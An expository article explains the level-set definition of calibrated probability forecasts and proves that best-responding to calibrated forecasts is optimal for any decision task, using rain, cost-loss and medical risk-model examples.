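# Calibrated predictions: the level-set definition and what it guarantees for decisions

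## Probability forecasts and the decisions made from them

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea for weather forecasts. Computer scientists now study it for any program that outputs probabilities, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of a disease. Much of the interest comes from decisions, because people usually have to act on a forecast before they know the outcome.

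### Cases, outcomes and forecasts

A forecaster faces a series of cases, such as days. Each case has features x, which are whatever the forecaster knows in advance (today's pressure, humidity and wind, say, for a forecast of tomorrow's rain), and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A predictor is a rule f that turns the features into a forecast f(x), a number between 0 and 1. The theory is the same whether the rule is a physical model of the atmosphere, a neural network or the habits of an experienced forecaster.

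Because y is always 0 or 1, its average over a set of cases is the share of those cases in which the event happened. A conditional average is the average over the cases that meet some condition. If X and Y are the features and outcome of a case drawn at random, then E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among cases with exactly the features x. This is the true probability of the event given everything the forecaster knows. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call the rule that outputs it the Bayes optimal predictor. Ideally, f would equal this predictor, but nobody observes it. A day is either wet or dry, and if the features are at all detailed, hardly any two days share the same x. Gopalan and Hu add that we cannot tell from large forecasting errors whether the weather is random or follows a pattern too complicated for the predictor to capture.

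A second conditional average, E[Y | f(X) = v], is much easier to estimate. It is the average outcome among all cases with forecast v, however much their features differ. If a predictor uses only a few distinct values, a year or two of records will give a fair estimate.

### Decision tasks and best response

A decision task consists of a set of actions and a utility U(a, y) for each pair of action a and outcome y. The utility is a number that measures how good the result is for the person who decides. Two people with the same actions open to them can have quite different utilities. If the event has probability p, the expected utility of action a is

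p · U(a, 1) + (1 − p) · U(a, 0),

which is the average the action would bring over many cases with that probability. The best response to p is the action with the highest expected utility. Sometimes two actions tie. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, a study of forecasts and the decisions people base on them, note that their results hold whichever way the decision maker breaks the tie.

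Suppose someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella gets utility 1 if the choice matches the weather (umbrella and rain, or no umbrella and no rain) and 0 otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, carrying the umbrella has expected utility p and leaving it at home has expected utility 1 − p, so the best response is to carry it when p is above one half. Hu and Wu (2024) use this task in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* and say that a decision maker "trusts" a forecast if they choose the best response with the forecast as p.

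Decision makers need not rank actions by their average result. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, compares this approach with a more cautious one, which ranks each action by the utility it reaches with at least some fixed probability, say 95%. Simeone proves that a decision maker using the cautious criterion doesn't need a full probability forecast, only a well-chosen set of outcomes that contains the real one with at least that probability. The theory of calibrated forecasts mostly concerns people who maximise expected utility, but they can be cautious too, because their utilities can give extra weight to large losses.

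### The cost-loss threshold

Meteorologists have long used a simple decision task to work out what a forecast is worth. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. A user must decide whether to protect against an event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms, and it prevents all damage. If ice forms and the user has no protection, the damage is L.

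Consider only the days on which the probability of ice is q. A user who protects pays C on every one of them. A user who does not protect pays L on a share q of the days and nothing on the rest, so the average expense is qL. Protection is therefore cheaper whenever C < qL, which is to say whenever

q > C/L.

When q equals C/L, protecting and accepting the risk have the same expected cost, and below C/L the user should accept the risk. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the rule to Thompson and Brier in 1955. A user who follows it may find that protection is usually unnecessary. If C is a tenth of L, as in an example from Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the user should protect at any probability above 0.1. On 100 days with a probability of 0.15, protection is unnecessary on about 85, but protecting every day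 costs 10L in total, compared with about 15L for never protecting.

Ratios this low seem to be common. The estimates Richardson collects from earlier studies are 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. There are only a few such studies, but all their estimates are far below one half.

A forecaster who announces only "ice" or "no ice" has to pick one threshold for every user, whereas a probability lets users choose their own. Carter assumes that the forecaster announces whichever is more likely, which treats every user as if their C/L were 0.5. Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast using data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for more than 1 mm of rain in a day, five days ahead, in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecast was worth up to 40% as much as a perfect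 one to users with a ratio near 0.3, and nothing to users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. The Centre's probability forecasts did better for every user and helped a much wider range of them, provided that each user chose the threshold that suited them best. Some of that gain is probably due to better information, since the probabilities came from an ensemble of model runs and the yes-or-no forecast from a single run. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) also mentions stock projections and traffic estimates as public forecasts with many users.

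The rule still applies when protection is only partial, or when an action has different costs in good and bad weather. Let a be the extra expense of protecting when the event does not come, and b the extra expense of not protecting when it does. Richardson's general formula gives the threshold as a/(a + b). In the original problem a is C and b is L − C, so the threshold is again C/L. In an umbrella example from Gopalan and Hu, a is 0.1 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day and b is 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without it, so the threshold is 0.1.

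The consequences also do not have to be sums of money. Richardson shows that if the best result (no expense) has utility 1 and the worst (the loss L) has utility 0, the threshold is 1 minus the utility of paying C for certain. For someone who cares only about average expense, and whose C is a tenth of L, that utility is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1, as before. Someone who dreads the large loss will mind the certain payment less by comparison. If they rate it at 0.95, they should protect at any probability above 0.05.

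### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecast after the outcome is known. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that grading could corrupt the forecasts, because a forecaster who knows the system may write down whatever scores well in place of what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if this never pays: someone who believes that the event has probability p cannot improve their expected score by announcing any other number. It is strictly proper if every other number does worse. The score that now bears Brier's name is, in its usual form for yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty (q − y)² for a forecast q. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is

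p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

A decision task yields a proper scoring rule if each forecast is scored by the utility a person gets from best responding to it. If the event has probability p, the forecast p leads by definition to an action with the highest expected utility at p. Any other forecast leads to the same action or to one that is no better, so forecasting p maximizes the expected score. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give this argument and apply it to virtually any decision problem. Foster and Hart show the converse, that every proper scoring rule comes from a decision task, and describe the result as well known, citing Savage (1971). Given a proper scoring rule, let the actions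 be announcements of a probability and let the utility be the score. The best response to p is then to announce p, and the resulting utility is the original score.

A score derived from a decision task need not be strictly proper. For a user with C/L = 0.1, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same action and receive the same score. The Brier score distinguishes them because it combines the expenses of many users with different ratios. Set L = 1 and suppose that users' costs C are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is q, users with C below q protect and the rest do not. Their average expense is q²/2 + (1 − q)y, which equals half the Brier penalty plus y/2, a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Richardson, who credits the connection to Murphy (1966), notes that real users seem to cluster at low ratios, so an even spread gives much of its weight to ratios that few real users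 may have.

### A thousand days of rain forecasts

Suppose a predictor forecasts the probability of rain on each of 1,000 days. The forecast is 0.2 on 500 days and 0.6 on the other 500. In each group of 500, the wind blows from the west on 250 days and from the east on 250. Rain falls as follows.

| Forecast | Wind | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | West | 250 | 0 |
| 0.2 | East | 250 | 100 |
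| 0.6 | West | 250 | 200 |
| 0.6 | East | 250 | 100 |

Protection against rain costs a user 1 per day, and rain on a day without protection costs 2. The user sees the forecast each morning and may or may not know the wind.

With C/L at one half, this user should protect at 0.6 and take the risk at 0.2 if the threshold rule is applied to the forecast f(x). But the rule was derived for q, the event's true probability, and the two can differ widely. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened, and among the forecasts of 0.8 or higher it rained only half the time. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.6 who trusted those forecasts would have paid 0.6L for protection each time, when going without would have cost 0.5L on average. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

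If a predictor matched E[Y | X = x] in every case, its forecasts could be used as true probabilities, but no record of wet and dry days can establish that a predictor does this. Gopalan and Hu illustrate the problem with someone who should carry an umbrella whenever the true probability of rain is at least 0.1, but whose predictor is known to be imperfect. Should this person still carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.1, or follow some other rule? More generally, what must be true of a forecast before someone who sees nothing else may use it as if it were the true probability?

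## The definition: averages within each set of equal predictions

A predictor f is calibrated if, for every value v that it gives as a forecast,

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v.

Checking this means averaging the outcomes of all the cases with forecast v and comparing that average with v. These cases make up the level set of v. Someone who sees only the forecast cannot tell these cases apart, so the average outcome on the level set is the relevant probability for that person.

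Gopalan and Hu define calibration this way. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025), Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson call it the "vanilla" definition, because theorists have since proposed dozens of others. Older papers on weather forecasting often call the property "reliability" or "validity".

The predictor in the thousand-day example is calibrated because the frequency of rain in each of its two level sets equals the forecast. On the 500 days with a forecast of 0.2, rain fell on 0 + 100 = 100 days, or 20%. On the 500 days with a forecast of 0.6, it fell on 200 + 100 = 300 days, or 60%. This check doesn't involve the wind or values such as 0.3 that the predictor never uses.

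The forecast and the record must concern the same event. In the winter of 1972–73, fourteen forecasters in St. Louis estimated both the chance of rain at particular rain gauges and the chance of rain somewhere in the metropolitan area. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found the forecasts for single points "quite reliable", but the average forecast for the whole area was much lower than the share of periods in which it rained somewhere in the area. They also cite a survey of almost 700 American forecasters. Only 40.1% preferred the official meaning of a rain probability, which is the average chance of rain at a point, and 35.6% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. A forecaster who meant rain anywhere in the area would look miscalibrated against a single gauge, even if they judged the weather very well.

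### Records and reliability diagrams

The definition uses expected values, but a forecaster's record is a finite list of forecasts p₁, …, p_d and outcomes y₁, …, y_d. For such a list, Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, writes the condition with sums. For every value v,

Σ yᵢ = Σ pᵢ,

where both sums run over the cases with pᵢ = v. The right-hand side is v times the number of such cases, so 50 forecasts of 0.2 require exactly 10 events. This version does not mention true probabilities at all, and Höltgen points out that forecasts can satisfy it and be useful even if the world is deterministic.

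Exact equality is hard to achieve with a short list of forecasts. Seven forecasts of 0.2, for example, would require 1.4 wet days, which is impossible. If no two forecasts are the same, every level set contains a single case, and the list is calibrated only if each forecast is 0 or 1 and correct. In practice, forecasters use a few values or analysts pool similar forecasts, and both tolerate small gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies.

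A record can also mislead by chance, and Höltgen gives a bound on how often this happens. If the forecasts for a large population are too high by 0.2 on average, at most about 10% of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. The same bound applies to a single level set if we treat its cases as the population. It does not cover cases from a different population, and next winter's weather may not resemble a random sample of past winters.

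Forecasters usually present such a record as a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration plot. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the share of cases in which the event happened. Each point represents a single forecast value or a range of values. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, an online tool from the American weather and ocean agency, uses ten ranges, each 10 percentage points wide. The points of a calibrated predictor lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast, and a point above it means the event happened more often.

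Derr and colleagues credit the first calibration plots to Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who ran several experiments with working forecasters in the 1970s. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes one in which two forecasters in Denver predicted daily high and low temperatures. Each time, they named a middle value and gave the probability that the temperature would fall in a 5°F interval around it. They made 122 forecasts. These are the results for the probabilities they used at least seven times.

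| Forecast | Times used | Share of cases with the temperature in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 22 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 22 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 31 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.86 |

On a reliability diagram, the points from 0.40 to 0.70 all lie below the diagonal, so the forecasters were too confident in their intervals. This is clearest at 0.60, where calibrated forecasts would have had about 19 of 31 temperatures in the interval and the forecasters had 11. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The point for 0.80 lies well above the diagonal, but it rests on only eight forecasts. All eight temperatures fell in the interval, which would happen about one time in six if the true probability were exactly 0.8 each time. Over all 122 forecasts, the average probability was 0.60 and the temperature was in the interval 46% of the time.

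Two other Denver forecasters instead chose intervals that they thought would contain the temperature with probability 50% or 75%. Over 132 occasions, the temperature fell in the 50% intervals 45% of the time and in the 75% intervals 73% of the time, so both points are close to the diagonal. It may be easier to choose an interval for a given probability than a probability for a given interval. But only two people did each task, so the difference in results could also be due to the forecasters themselves.

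### Forecast errors

There are two other ways to write the condition. The expression E[Y | f(X)], with no particular value v, stands for the average outcome on whichever level set the case belongs to. The condition for all values at once is therefore

f(X) = E[Y | f(X)].

The other form is about the forecast error, Y − f(X). It says that for every function g of the forecast,

E[g(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = 0.

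To see why this is equivalent, suppose that the predictor uses finitely many values, and let P(v) be the share of cases with forecast v. If we sort the cases by forecast, the left-hand side becomes

Σ P(v) · g(v) · (E[Y | f(X) = v] − v),

with one term for each v. If the predictor is calibrated, every bracket is zero, so the sum is zero whatever g is. For the other direction, choose a g that equals 1 at one particular value v and 0 everywhere else. Only the term for v remains, and it can be zero only if the bracket is zero. Doing this for each v in turn gives back the original definition.

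In statistical terms, a forecaster is calibrated when the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every function of the forecast. The first condition is necessary because a forecaster who is 0.1 too high on average at every level also has errors uncorrelated with every function of the forecast, but is not calibrated.

Suppose a ticket costs f(X) and pays 1 if it rains. A gambler sees only the forecast f(X) and decides how many tickets to buy or sell. Let g(v) be the number bought when the forecast is v, with sales counted as negative. The left-hand side of the equation is then the gambler's average profit, so a predictor is calibrated if and only if no such plan makes or loses money on average.

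### Simulated outcomes

Gopalan and Hu describe calibration as a form of indistinguishability. They compare each real outcome with a simulated one, drawn by tossing a biased coin that gives 1 with probability f(x). The predictor f is calibrated exactly when, for a random case, the pair of forecast and real outcome has the same distribution as the pair of forecast and simulated outcome.

To prove this, we only need to compare the outcomes, because the forecasts are the same in both distributions. Among cases with forecast v, the simulated outcome is 1 with probability v, and the real outcome is 1 with probability E[Y | f(X) = v]. The probability of a 1 determines the whole distribution of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, so the two distributions match if and only if E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for every v.

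In the thousand-day example, the probability that a randomly drawn day has both a forecast of 0.2 and rain is 0.1, because there are 100 such days. The simulation gives the same probability, since half the days have a forecast of 0.2 and a fifth of those would be wet. The probabilities also match for dry days and for the forecast of 0.6. Someone given the forecast and outcome for one random day can therefore do no better than guess whether the outcome is real or simulated.

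They could do better if they also knew the wind direction. Among the 250 days with a west wind and a forecast of 0.2, the simulation would produce about 50 wet days, but in reality there were none. Seeing the days in order might also help, because real wet days tend to come in spells, unlike independent coin tosses. Calibration only rules out tests that use the forecast and outcome of a single random case. If a predictor is not calibrated, Gopalan and Hu prove that the best such test has an advantage equal to the predictor's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the average outcome on that forecast's level set.

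### Different predictors have different level sets

Each predictor has its own level sets, so calibration requires different checks for different predictors, even on the same cases. The next table gives four predictors' forecasts for the thousand days. Its columns are the four groups of 250 days from the original example, labeled by the original forecast and the wind.

| | 0.2, west | 0.2, east | 0.6, west | 0.6, east | Calibrated? |
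|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of days with rain* | *0* | *0.4* | *0.8* | *0.4* | |
| Original predictor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Predictor that uses the wind | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Overconfident predictor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| Constant predictor | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

The predictor that uses the wind has three level sets. The level set for 0.4 contains both groups of east-wind days, and it rained on 200 of those 500 days, so this predictor is calibrated. On an east-wind day with an original forecast of 0.6, it predicts 0.4. Two calibrated predictors thus give different probabilities of rain for the same day. Gopalan and Hu note that the two numbers don't contradict each other, because they are averages over different sets of days.

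If the original forecast and the wind are all there is to know about a day, the shares in the first row are the true probabilities. The original forecast of 0.2 is the average of 0 and 0.4, the true probabilities in the two groups that the predictor does not tell apart. Every forecast from a calibrated predictor is the average of the true probabilities across the cases that receive that forecast. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a paper on how models can learn what they do not know, includes this average in its definition of calibration to emphasise that a model can ignore some features and still be calibrated.

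A very small change in the forecasts can split a level set and destroy calibration. If the original predictor forecast 0.201 instead of 0.2 on days with an east wind, no user would notice. But it would then rain on none of the 250 days with a forecast of 0.2 and on 40% of the 250 days with a forecast of 0.201. Merging two level sets of a calibrated predictor and forecasting their joint average keeps it calibrated. Merging all the level sets gives the constant predictor, which always forecasts the base rate of 0.4. This predictor has no resolution, meaning that the average outcomes on its level sets do not spread around the base rate.

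### Three conditions that differ from calibration

A calibrated predictor's average forecast equals the base rate, because its forecast equals the frequency of the outcome within each level set. But a predictor can match the base rate without being calibrated. The overconfident predictor's average forecast is 0.4, and it rained on 400 of the thousand days, but it rained on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.1 and on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.7.

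A Bayes optimal predictor forecasts the true probability of every individual case. Such a predictor is calibrated, because every case with forecast v has true probability v, so their average is also v. But a calibrated predictor need not be Bayes optimal. The original predictor is calibrated, yet its forecast is wrong by 0.2 in each of the four groups, too high in two and too low in the other two. Noarov and Roth (2023) describe how a calibrated predictor can consistently underestimate outcomes in a recognisable group of cases if it compensates by overestimating elsewhere.

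Finally, calibration differs from accuracy, which is how often a predictor gives more than half the probability to the outcome that occurs. The original predictor and the overconfident one favour rain on the same 500 days, and both are right on 700 days out of 1,000, but only the original is calibrated. Even a predictor that always favours the right outcome can be uncalibrated. If it says 0.7 on every wet day and 0.3 on every dry day, it rains on all of the days with a forecast of 0.7, rather than 70% of them. A calibrated predictor can also be wrong often, as the constant predictor is on 400 days. But when a predictor is calibrated, each forecast tells us how often the favoured outcome will fail to occur, which is 20% of the time at a forecast of 0.2 and 40% at 0.6.

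### The four levels used in medicine

Medical statisticians have ranked several of these conditions by strength. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proposed four levels of calibration for models that estimate a patient's risk of a disease or other event. Each level implies the ones below it.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast equals the overall event rate |
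| Weak | Forecasts are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same forecast, the event rate equals the forecast |
| Strong | The event rate equals the forecast for every combination of features in the model |

The level-set definition is moderate calibration. The requirement for weak calibration needs some explanation. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at one half and grows without limit as p approaches 1. An analyst takes the forecasts and the real outcomes and fits the model

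log-odds of the event = a + b · log-odds of the forecast.

The number b is the calibration slope. Weak calibration means that the best fit has a = 0 and b = 1, so the forecasts need no correction of this form. For the overconfident predictor, b is about 0.59. A slope below 1 means that high forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low, which Van Calster and colleagues say is the most common fault. It typically happens when a model fits noise in its training data.

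All four levels require the forecast error Y − f(X) to satisfy E[g · (Y − f(X))] = 0, but for different sets of functions g. Mean calibration requires this only for constant g. Weak calibration also requires it when g is the log-odds of the forecast, a condition that follows from the usual method of fitting a logistic model. Moderate calibration requires it for every function of the forecast, and strong calibration for every function of the features.

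Van Calster and colleagues use simulated patients to show that a model can meet one level of calibration and fail the next. In one simulation, risk depended on the logarithm of a measurement such as a blood marker, but the fitted model used the measurement itself. The model was perfectly calibrated in the weak sense on the 10,000 patients in the development data, as standard fitting methods guarantee. A more flexible curve through the same data strayed from the diagonal, so moderate calibration failed. In another simulation, the model gave too much weight to two features and too little to two others. The errors cancelled out among patients with the same forecast, so the model was moderately calibrated, but its forecasts for particular combinations of features were wrong.

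Strong calibration would be better for individual patients, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. Their simulated patients had four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. In a sample of 100 patients, many combinations had only one patient, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to develop the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed rates for the combinations still did not match the predicted risks. With 10 million of each, they matched almost perfectly. Van Calster and colleagues also worry that researchers who aim for strong calibration will build models that are too complex for their data. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration and testing it on at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not.

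Even strong calibration is relative to the features in the model. Two patients with identical features may still have different risks because they differ in something the model leaves out, such as an unmeasured gene.

Published studies often report a slope, but a slope near 1 is evidence only of weak calibration, so it can make a model look better calibrated than the evidence allows. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. Their slopes range from 0.65, for a model whose risks are too extreme, to 2.69, for one whose risks are much too moderate. The best model has a slope of 1.03, and the paper concludes from this and two error scores that the model's forecasts closely matched event rates across the whole range. But its average gap between forecast and event rate was 0.07 (95% confidence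 interval 0.06 to 0.14), so the data are compatible with quite large errors.

A full calibration curve shows which forecasts are too high or too low. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tests a model that estimates the risk of digestive tract cancer in patients with iron deficiency anaemia. The curve stays close to the diagonal up to a forecast of about 17%. Above that, the forecasts are too high, and at a forecast of 30% the observed rate is only around 20%. The effect of this error is limited because about 92% of the patients had forecasts below 17.5%, and the rest would belong to the "very high risk" group in any case.

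### Why group by forecast?

We can also compare averages on groups other than level sets. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, start with a single case. Hardly any other case has the same features, so we have to group it with cases that differ from it and compare the group's average forecast with its average outcome. We could choose cases with similar forecasts, but we could equally choose cases with similar features.

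Höltgen and Williamson suggest that grouping by forecast became standard partly by historical accident. Until well into the 1970s, most research on probability forecasts came from meteorology, where the people who checked forecasts had the outcomes but not the information behind the forecasts. Forecasters also tended to use a short list of round numbers, so grouping by forecast looked natural. Some forecasters first sorted weather situations into categories of likelihood, then attached a probability to each category. When statisticians took up the subject, they kept the weather example but allowed other groups. Philip Dawid, for instance, allowed roughly any selection of days that did not depend on the outcomes.

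Höltgen's 2026 paper defines calibration more generally, for any set of cases. Forecasts are calibrated on a set if their sum equals the number of events that occur in it. On this view, the purpose of a probability is to predict how many events will happen, not which ones, and cases with equal forecasts form just one kind of set on which we might want the count to be right.

The choice of sets determines how strict the requirement is. If the sums had to match on every possible set, they would have to match on sets with a single case, so every forecast would have to be 0 or 1 and correct. If they only have to match on a few sets, very bad forecasts can pass. Höltgen and Williamson imagine groups in which half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and a predictor that always predicts the opposite of the outcome. In each group the average forecast and the average outcome are both one half, although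 every forecast is as wrong as possible. Grouping cases by forecast reveals the errors, because the event never happens when the forecast is 1. Another remedy, the idea behind multicalibration, is to choose groups by their features and require calibration on the level sets within each group.

Höltgen's own argument for level sets is based on decisions. Suppose someone loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units by getting caught in the rain without one. Their best response is to carry the umbrella when the forecast is above 0.25. Their total loss over a year depends only on the number of dry days with the umbrella and the number of rainy days without it. The forecasts will predict this total correctly if their sum equals the number of rainy days, both among the days with forecasts above 0.25 and among the days with forecasts below it. This condition is much weaker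 than calibration on every level set.

A public forecast also has to work for people with other thresholds, such as 0.1 or 0.6. The days below any threshold are made up of whole level sets, so if the sums of forecasts and outcomes match on each level set, they match on both sides of every threshold. Conversely, if they match on both sides of every threshold, they match on each level set, because two neighbouring thresholds can be chosen with only that level set between them. The forecasts therefore predict the total loss correctly for every user with a fixed threshold if and only if they are calibrated on level sets. Höltgen adds that this depends on the stakes being the same every day. If an umbrella is less useful in a strong wind, the relevant sets depend on the wind as well as the forecast.

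## Why acting as if the forecast were true is the best rule based on the forecast alone

Someone who sees only the forecast needs a rule that assigns an action to each forecast. In the thousand-day example, the forecast is either 0.2 or 0.6, and the person can either protect or accept the risk, so there are four possible rules. Protection costs 1 per day, and rain on a day without protection costs 2. The table shows what each rule costs.

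| Rule | 500 days with a forecast of 0.2 | 500 days with a forecast of 0.6 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect at 0.6 only | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Never protect | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Always protect | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Protect at 0.2 only | 500 | 600 | 1,100 |

What the user does at 0.2 doesn't affect the costs at 0.6, so they can pick the smaller number in each column separately. At 0.2, rain fell on 100 days, so accepting the risk cost 200 and protection would have cost 500. At 0.6, rain fell on 300 days, so accepting the risk would have cost 600 and protection cost 500. The cheapest rule is therefore to protect only at 0.6, which is also the best response to the forecasts because the user's threshold is 0.5.

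The cheapest rule depends on the user. Someone who pays only 0.2 for protection and still loses 2 in unprotected rain has a threshold of 0.1. If they trust the forecasts, they will protect every day, at a total cost of 200. The other three rules would cost them 300, 700 and 800. Someone who pays 1.4 for protection and faces the same loss has a threshold of 0.7. If they trust the forecasts, they will never protect, which costs 800, while every other rule costs at least 900. These two users and the earlier one all follow different rules, and each does best by treating the same forecasts as true probabilities.

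### The theorem and its proof

Let f be a calibrated predictor. Then for every decision task, and for every rule r that assigns an action to each forecast,

E[U(b(f(X)), Y)] ≥ E[U(r(f(X)), Y)],

where b(v) is the best response to the forecast v in that task. In words, nobody who decides from the forecast alone can get a higher average utility than someone who best responds to it.

The claim fixes the predictor first, then the task, then the competing rule, so the same forecasts have to work for every task, including ones nobody had thought of when the forecaster built the predictor. If the task came first, the claim would be nearly empty, because a forecaster who knew a user's threshold could announce 1 whenever protection was the better choice and 0 otherwise. The user would be right to act on those numbers, even though they would be useless as probabilities.

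The best response b depends only on the user's utilities, so the user can work it out without any record of past forecasts. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as well known and emphasises that it holds for any utility function and any distribution of cases.

For the proof, suppose that the predictor uses finitely many values. As before, P(v) is the share of cases with forecast v. Write q(v) for E[Y | f(X) = v], the frequency of the event among those cases. Then for any rule r:

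1. E[U(r(f(X)), Y)] = Σ P(v) · E[U(r(v), Y) | f(X) = v]
2. = Σ P(v) · (q(v) · U(r(v), 1) + (1 − q(v)) · U(r(v), 0))
3. = Σ P(v) · (v · U(r(v), 1) + (1 − v) · U(r(v), 0))
4. ≤ Σ P(v) · (v · U(b(v), 1) + (1 − v) · U(b(v), 0))
5. = E[U(b(f(X)), Y)].

Line 1 sorts the cases by forecast. All the cases with forecast v get the same action, r(v). Line 2 writes out the average over the two possible outcomes. The user does not know q(v), but calibration means that q(v) = v, which gives line 3. In line 4 we replace r(v) with b(v) at each v separately. By definition, b(v) has the highest expected utility when the probability is v, so no term in the sum can get smaller. Line 5 repeats the first three lines in reverse, with b in place of r.

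Simeone gives essentially the same proof for outcomes with any number of values. Choosing at random between actions would not help the user, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the actions' expected utilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

The user does best on average over each level set, but the best response can still be the wrong choice for some groups of days within it. On the 250 days with a forecast of 0.6 and an east wind, protection cost 250, whereas accepting the risk would have cost 200 because rain fell on only 100 of those days. The user accepts the extra 50 because they can't tell these days from the 250 west-wind days with the same forecast, on which protection saved 150.

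### Four premises

Besides calibration, the proof relies on four assumptions about the user and the world.

- The user acts on the forecast alone. Line 1 has one action, r(v), for the whole level set. A user who also knew the wind could treat days with the same forecast differently and bring the cost of the thousand days down to 650.
- The utility depends only on the action and the outcome. This is why line 2 needs only the frequency of rain at each forecast. That would not be enough if the stakes changed with the wind, as in Höltgen's example.
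- The goal is to maximise expected utility. Kiyani and colleagues note that almost all research on calibration and decisions assumes this. Someone who ranked actions by the cost they could rule out with 95% probability would protect even at 0.2, although accepting the risk is cheaper on average.
- The outcome does not depend on the forecast or the action. In the proof, q(v) stays the same whichever rule the user follows. Nobody changes the weather by carrying an umbrella, but a doctor who treats the patients with high forecasts changes how many of them fall ill.

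The proof requires no assumption about how the outcomes arise. The expected values can be averages over a finite record, as in the thousand-day example, and the result holds even if wet days come in spells.

### Costs that the user can work out in advance

A calibrated forecast also lets users calculate how much they will lose from their decisions. When the forecast is 0.2, a user who accepts the risk can expect to lose 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. When it is 0.6, the user protects and loses 1. Over the thousand days, these expected losses add up to 500 × 0.4 + 500 × 1 = 700, which is exactly the user's actual total loss.

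This follows from the first three lines of the proof. Line 1 starts with the average utility the user gets, and line 3 contains only the forecasts, the share of days with each forecast, and the user's utilities. Because r can be any rule, the estimates are right for bad rules as well as good ones. From the forecasts alone, the user would predict costs of 800, 1,000 and 1,100 for the other three rules in the table. Höltgen's argument in the previous section about the yearly losses of umbrella carriers is the same result for users with a fixed threshold. Simeone says that a calibrated model makes performance "predictable" and treats this as a benefit separate from choosing well.

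A user can choose well and still get the cost wrong. The overconfident predictor forecasts 0.1 when the calibrated one forecasts 0.2, and 0.7 when the calibrated one forecasts 0.6. Each pair lies on the same side of 0.5, so a user with that threshold takes the same actions and again pays 700. But the same calculation with the overconfident forecasts gives 500 × 0.1 × 2 + 500 × 1 = 600. A user who set aside 600 for the thousand days would be 100 short, although they could not have made better decisions from the forecasts.

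For some rules the errors cancel out. If this user never protected, they would expect to lose 100 on the days with a forecast of 0.1 and 700 on the days with a forecast of 0.7. The total of 800 is correct only because the first estimate is 100 too low and the second is 100 too high. Calibration guarantees the right estimate on each level set, so the total doesn't depend on errors cancelling.

### The converse

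If a predictor is not calibrated, trusting it is a mistake in at least one decision task. To prove this, take a forecast v, made in a share P(v) of the cases, for which the event's frequency q(v) in those cases differs from v. Choose a number t strictly between v and q(v), and consider a user whose protection costs t and who loses 1 if the event happens without protection, so that their threshold is t.

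If v < t < q(v), a user who trusts the forecast goes without protection and loses q(v) on average, when protection would have cost only t. If q(v) < t < v, the user pays t for protection, when going without would have cost only q(v) on average. Either way, the user could save an average of P(v) · |q(v) − t| per case by changing only what they do at v, so best response is not the best rule in this task.

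With the overconfident predictor, we can take t = 0.15, which lies between the forecast of 0.1 and the frequency of 0.2. If rain without protection still costs 2, protection costs 0.3. At a forecast of 0.1, the user goes unprotected and loses 200 over 500 days, whereas protection would have cost 150. At a forecast of 0.7, they protect, which is the right choice. Trusting the forecasts therefore costs them 50.

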